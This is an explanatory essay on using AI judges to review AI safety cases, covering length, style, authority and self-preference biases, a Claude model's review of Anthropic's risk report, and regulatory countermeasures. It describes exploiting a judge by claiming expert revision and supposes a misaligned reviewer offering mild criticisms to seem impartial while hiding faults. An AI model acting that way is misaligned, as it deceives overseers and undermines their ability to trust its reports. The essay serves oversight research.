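The length of an answer can sway AI reviewers. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which tested models that handle both images and text, found that length biased them even more than the order of the answers did, and some strongly favoured long answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found a style bias that could disadvantage models trained on text with less formatting (such as headings and bold type). The measured bias varied more than sevenfold among the judging models before the researchers tried to correct it, so a regulator can't assume that one model's weaknesses apply to another.

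But judges do not always prefer longer answers. *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026) found a correlation of at most 0.15 between an answer's length and its score. GPT-5's answers were two to four times as long as those of smaller models trained for the task, but the extra length did not raise their scores. Wordiness may impress a judge less when technical questions have clearer answers, but much of a safety case is harder to mark than an answer about polymers.

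*BiasScope* (2026) describes a bias in which a model judge rates identical content differently after being told that experts have polished it. A developer could exploit this by adding one sentence about expert revision. A regulator could remove such statements before the model reads the file, and check separately whether any outside review took place.

It is harder to tell whether models favour their own writing. As *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out, a model may prefer its own text because that text is better. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, avoided this problem by having ten models judge sets of story requirements chosen from a shared list, so writing style could not affect the judgments. The judges no longer favoured their own sets when they did not know who had chosen them. When a label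 named the chooser, they scored sets higher if labelled as their own and lower if labelled as another's, even when the label was wrong.

A regulator should therefore hide from any model that reviews a file which model helped write it. This may not be enough, because a real safety file contains prose that the reviewing model might recognise. *MM-JudgeBias* found that judges tended to favour their own answers when they read the full text.

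A language model might be more useful for suggesting defeaters than for giving a verdict, since people can check each suggestion. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) uses 171 defeaters that an AI system generated for two industrial safety cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Human reviewers scored each component of a defeater 0 if it was absent, 1 if generic and 2 if specific and reasonable. The middle score matters because a model can easily write "the sensor might fail" about almost any machine.

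Such scores measure the quality of the suggestions, but not how many real problems the model missed or whether people find more with its help. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) had language models review four safety cases written by experts, which is too few to establish how reliable the models are in general. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* describes AI tools for finding defeaters as promising, but limited in coverage and still dependent on human judgement. Giving half the reviewers a model's help in the experiment with planted flaws could show whether it helps them find more flaws.

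### Claude's review of Anthropic's risk assessment

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report includes a section in which Claude assesses the company's conclusions about misalignment. According to Constantin, the company gave an instance of its model Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or redacted too much of what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes.

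Claude acknowledged its conflict of interest as "a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models". It called the section candid and largely faithful, but made three criticisms. First, one part was more reassuring than the full record supported. Second, a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some tests had leaked into the training data. Third, Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that Claude considered among the most informative about the models' alignment, although Anthropic could have published a less detailed version.

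A reader of the public report could not have made the criticism about the redacted incident. Claude also disclosed that senior staff had disagreed about whether to raise the risk level. Human reviewers with the same access might have found all this too, but they would probably have needed more than 24 minutes.

The favourable verdict is much weaker evidence than the criticisms. Mythos 5 is one of the models the section assesses, and a model trying to hide its faults would also have called the section candid. Staff can check the criticisms whatever the model's motives. But a misaligned model could include a few modest criticisms to seem impartial, so the absence of more serious ones is not very reassuring.

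Anthropic could have asked another company's model to do the review, but would have had to show it confidential material. Results from Chae and colleagues also suggest that a model may be too harsh on work it identifies as a rival's. It would be safer to have either model list specific problems and the records that support them, and leave the verdict to people outside Anthropic.

The review also had limited influence. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that, with more time, two of them would have been worth addressing in more detail, but it published the report anyway. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the report but had not done so (thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*).

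### Cheaper changes to the review

Regulators could also try four measures that need no new institution: fixed questions, page limits, a restatement of the evidence and an assigned opponent. The evidence for them is indirect because it comes from other settings or from reviews without a comparison group.

Reviewers can write down their questions, and the results that would satisfy them, before they open the file. This makes it harder for a persuasive argument to change what they look for. BlackBerry QNX's experience suggests that the choice of questions matters, and Frankel and Kartik's model supports committing to a scoring rule in advance. But developers will write their files to fit any questions they know about, so a regulator could publish the topics and keep some of the questions secret.

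A page limit would save reviewers time. Anthropic's August report runs to 186 pages, and thezvi found it "a rough one to fully get through" and apologised in advance for mistakes. The limit should cover only the argument, because limiting the test results would give developers an excuse to leave out bad ones. A limit would not stop polished writing from misleading reviewers. Cover letters on Freelancer.com were short, but they still stopped being informative once AI could write them. A strict limit could also favour developers with skilled writers, who can fit more into the same number of pages.

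Someone independent could restate each developer's evidence in the same plain format. If reviewers read this version instead of the developer's, the developer's prose can't sway them. The edited economics papers suggest that this could remove a writing advantage of about 0.2 standard deviations, and Chae and colleagues found that models stopped favouring their own work when they judged it with style and labels removed. The person restating the evidence might drop an important qualification or misunderstand a test, so the developer should be able to correct factual errors, and reviewers should have the original test results. A restatement also can't restore anything the developer left out.

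The regulator can pay an opponent to look for what is missing from the file and argue that it does not justify approval. Barrett's team used counter-cases to challenge DeepMind's argument, though that review had no comparison group. A superior could still dismiss an objection in conversation, as may have happened with the CTV building, so the developer should have to answer each objection in writing, and someone who works for neither side should judge the answer.

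Paying the opponent for every objection would encourage trivial ones, and paying only for refusals would encourage exaggeration. Following the Gujarat experiment, the regulator could instead pay a flat fee that covers a thorough investigation, plus a bonus for objections that an independent expert upholds.
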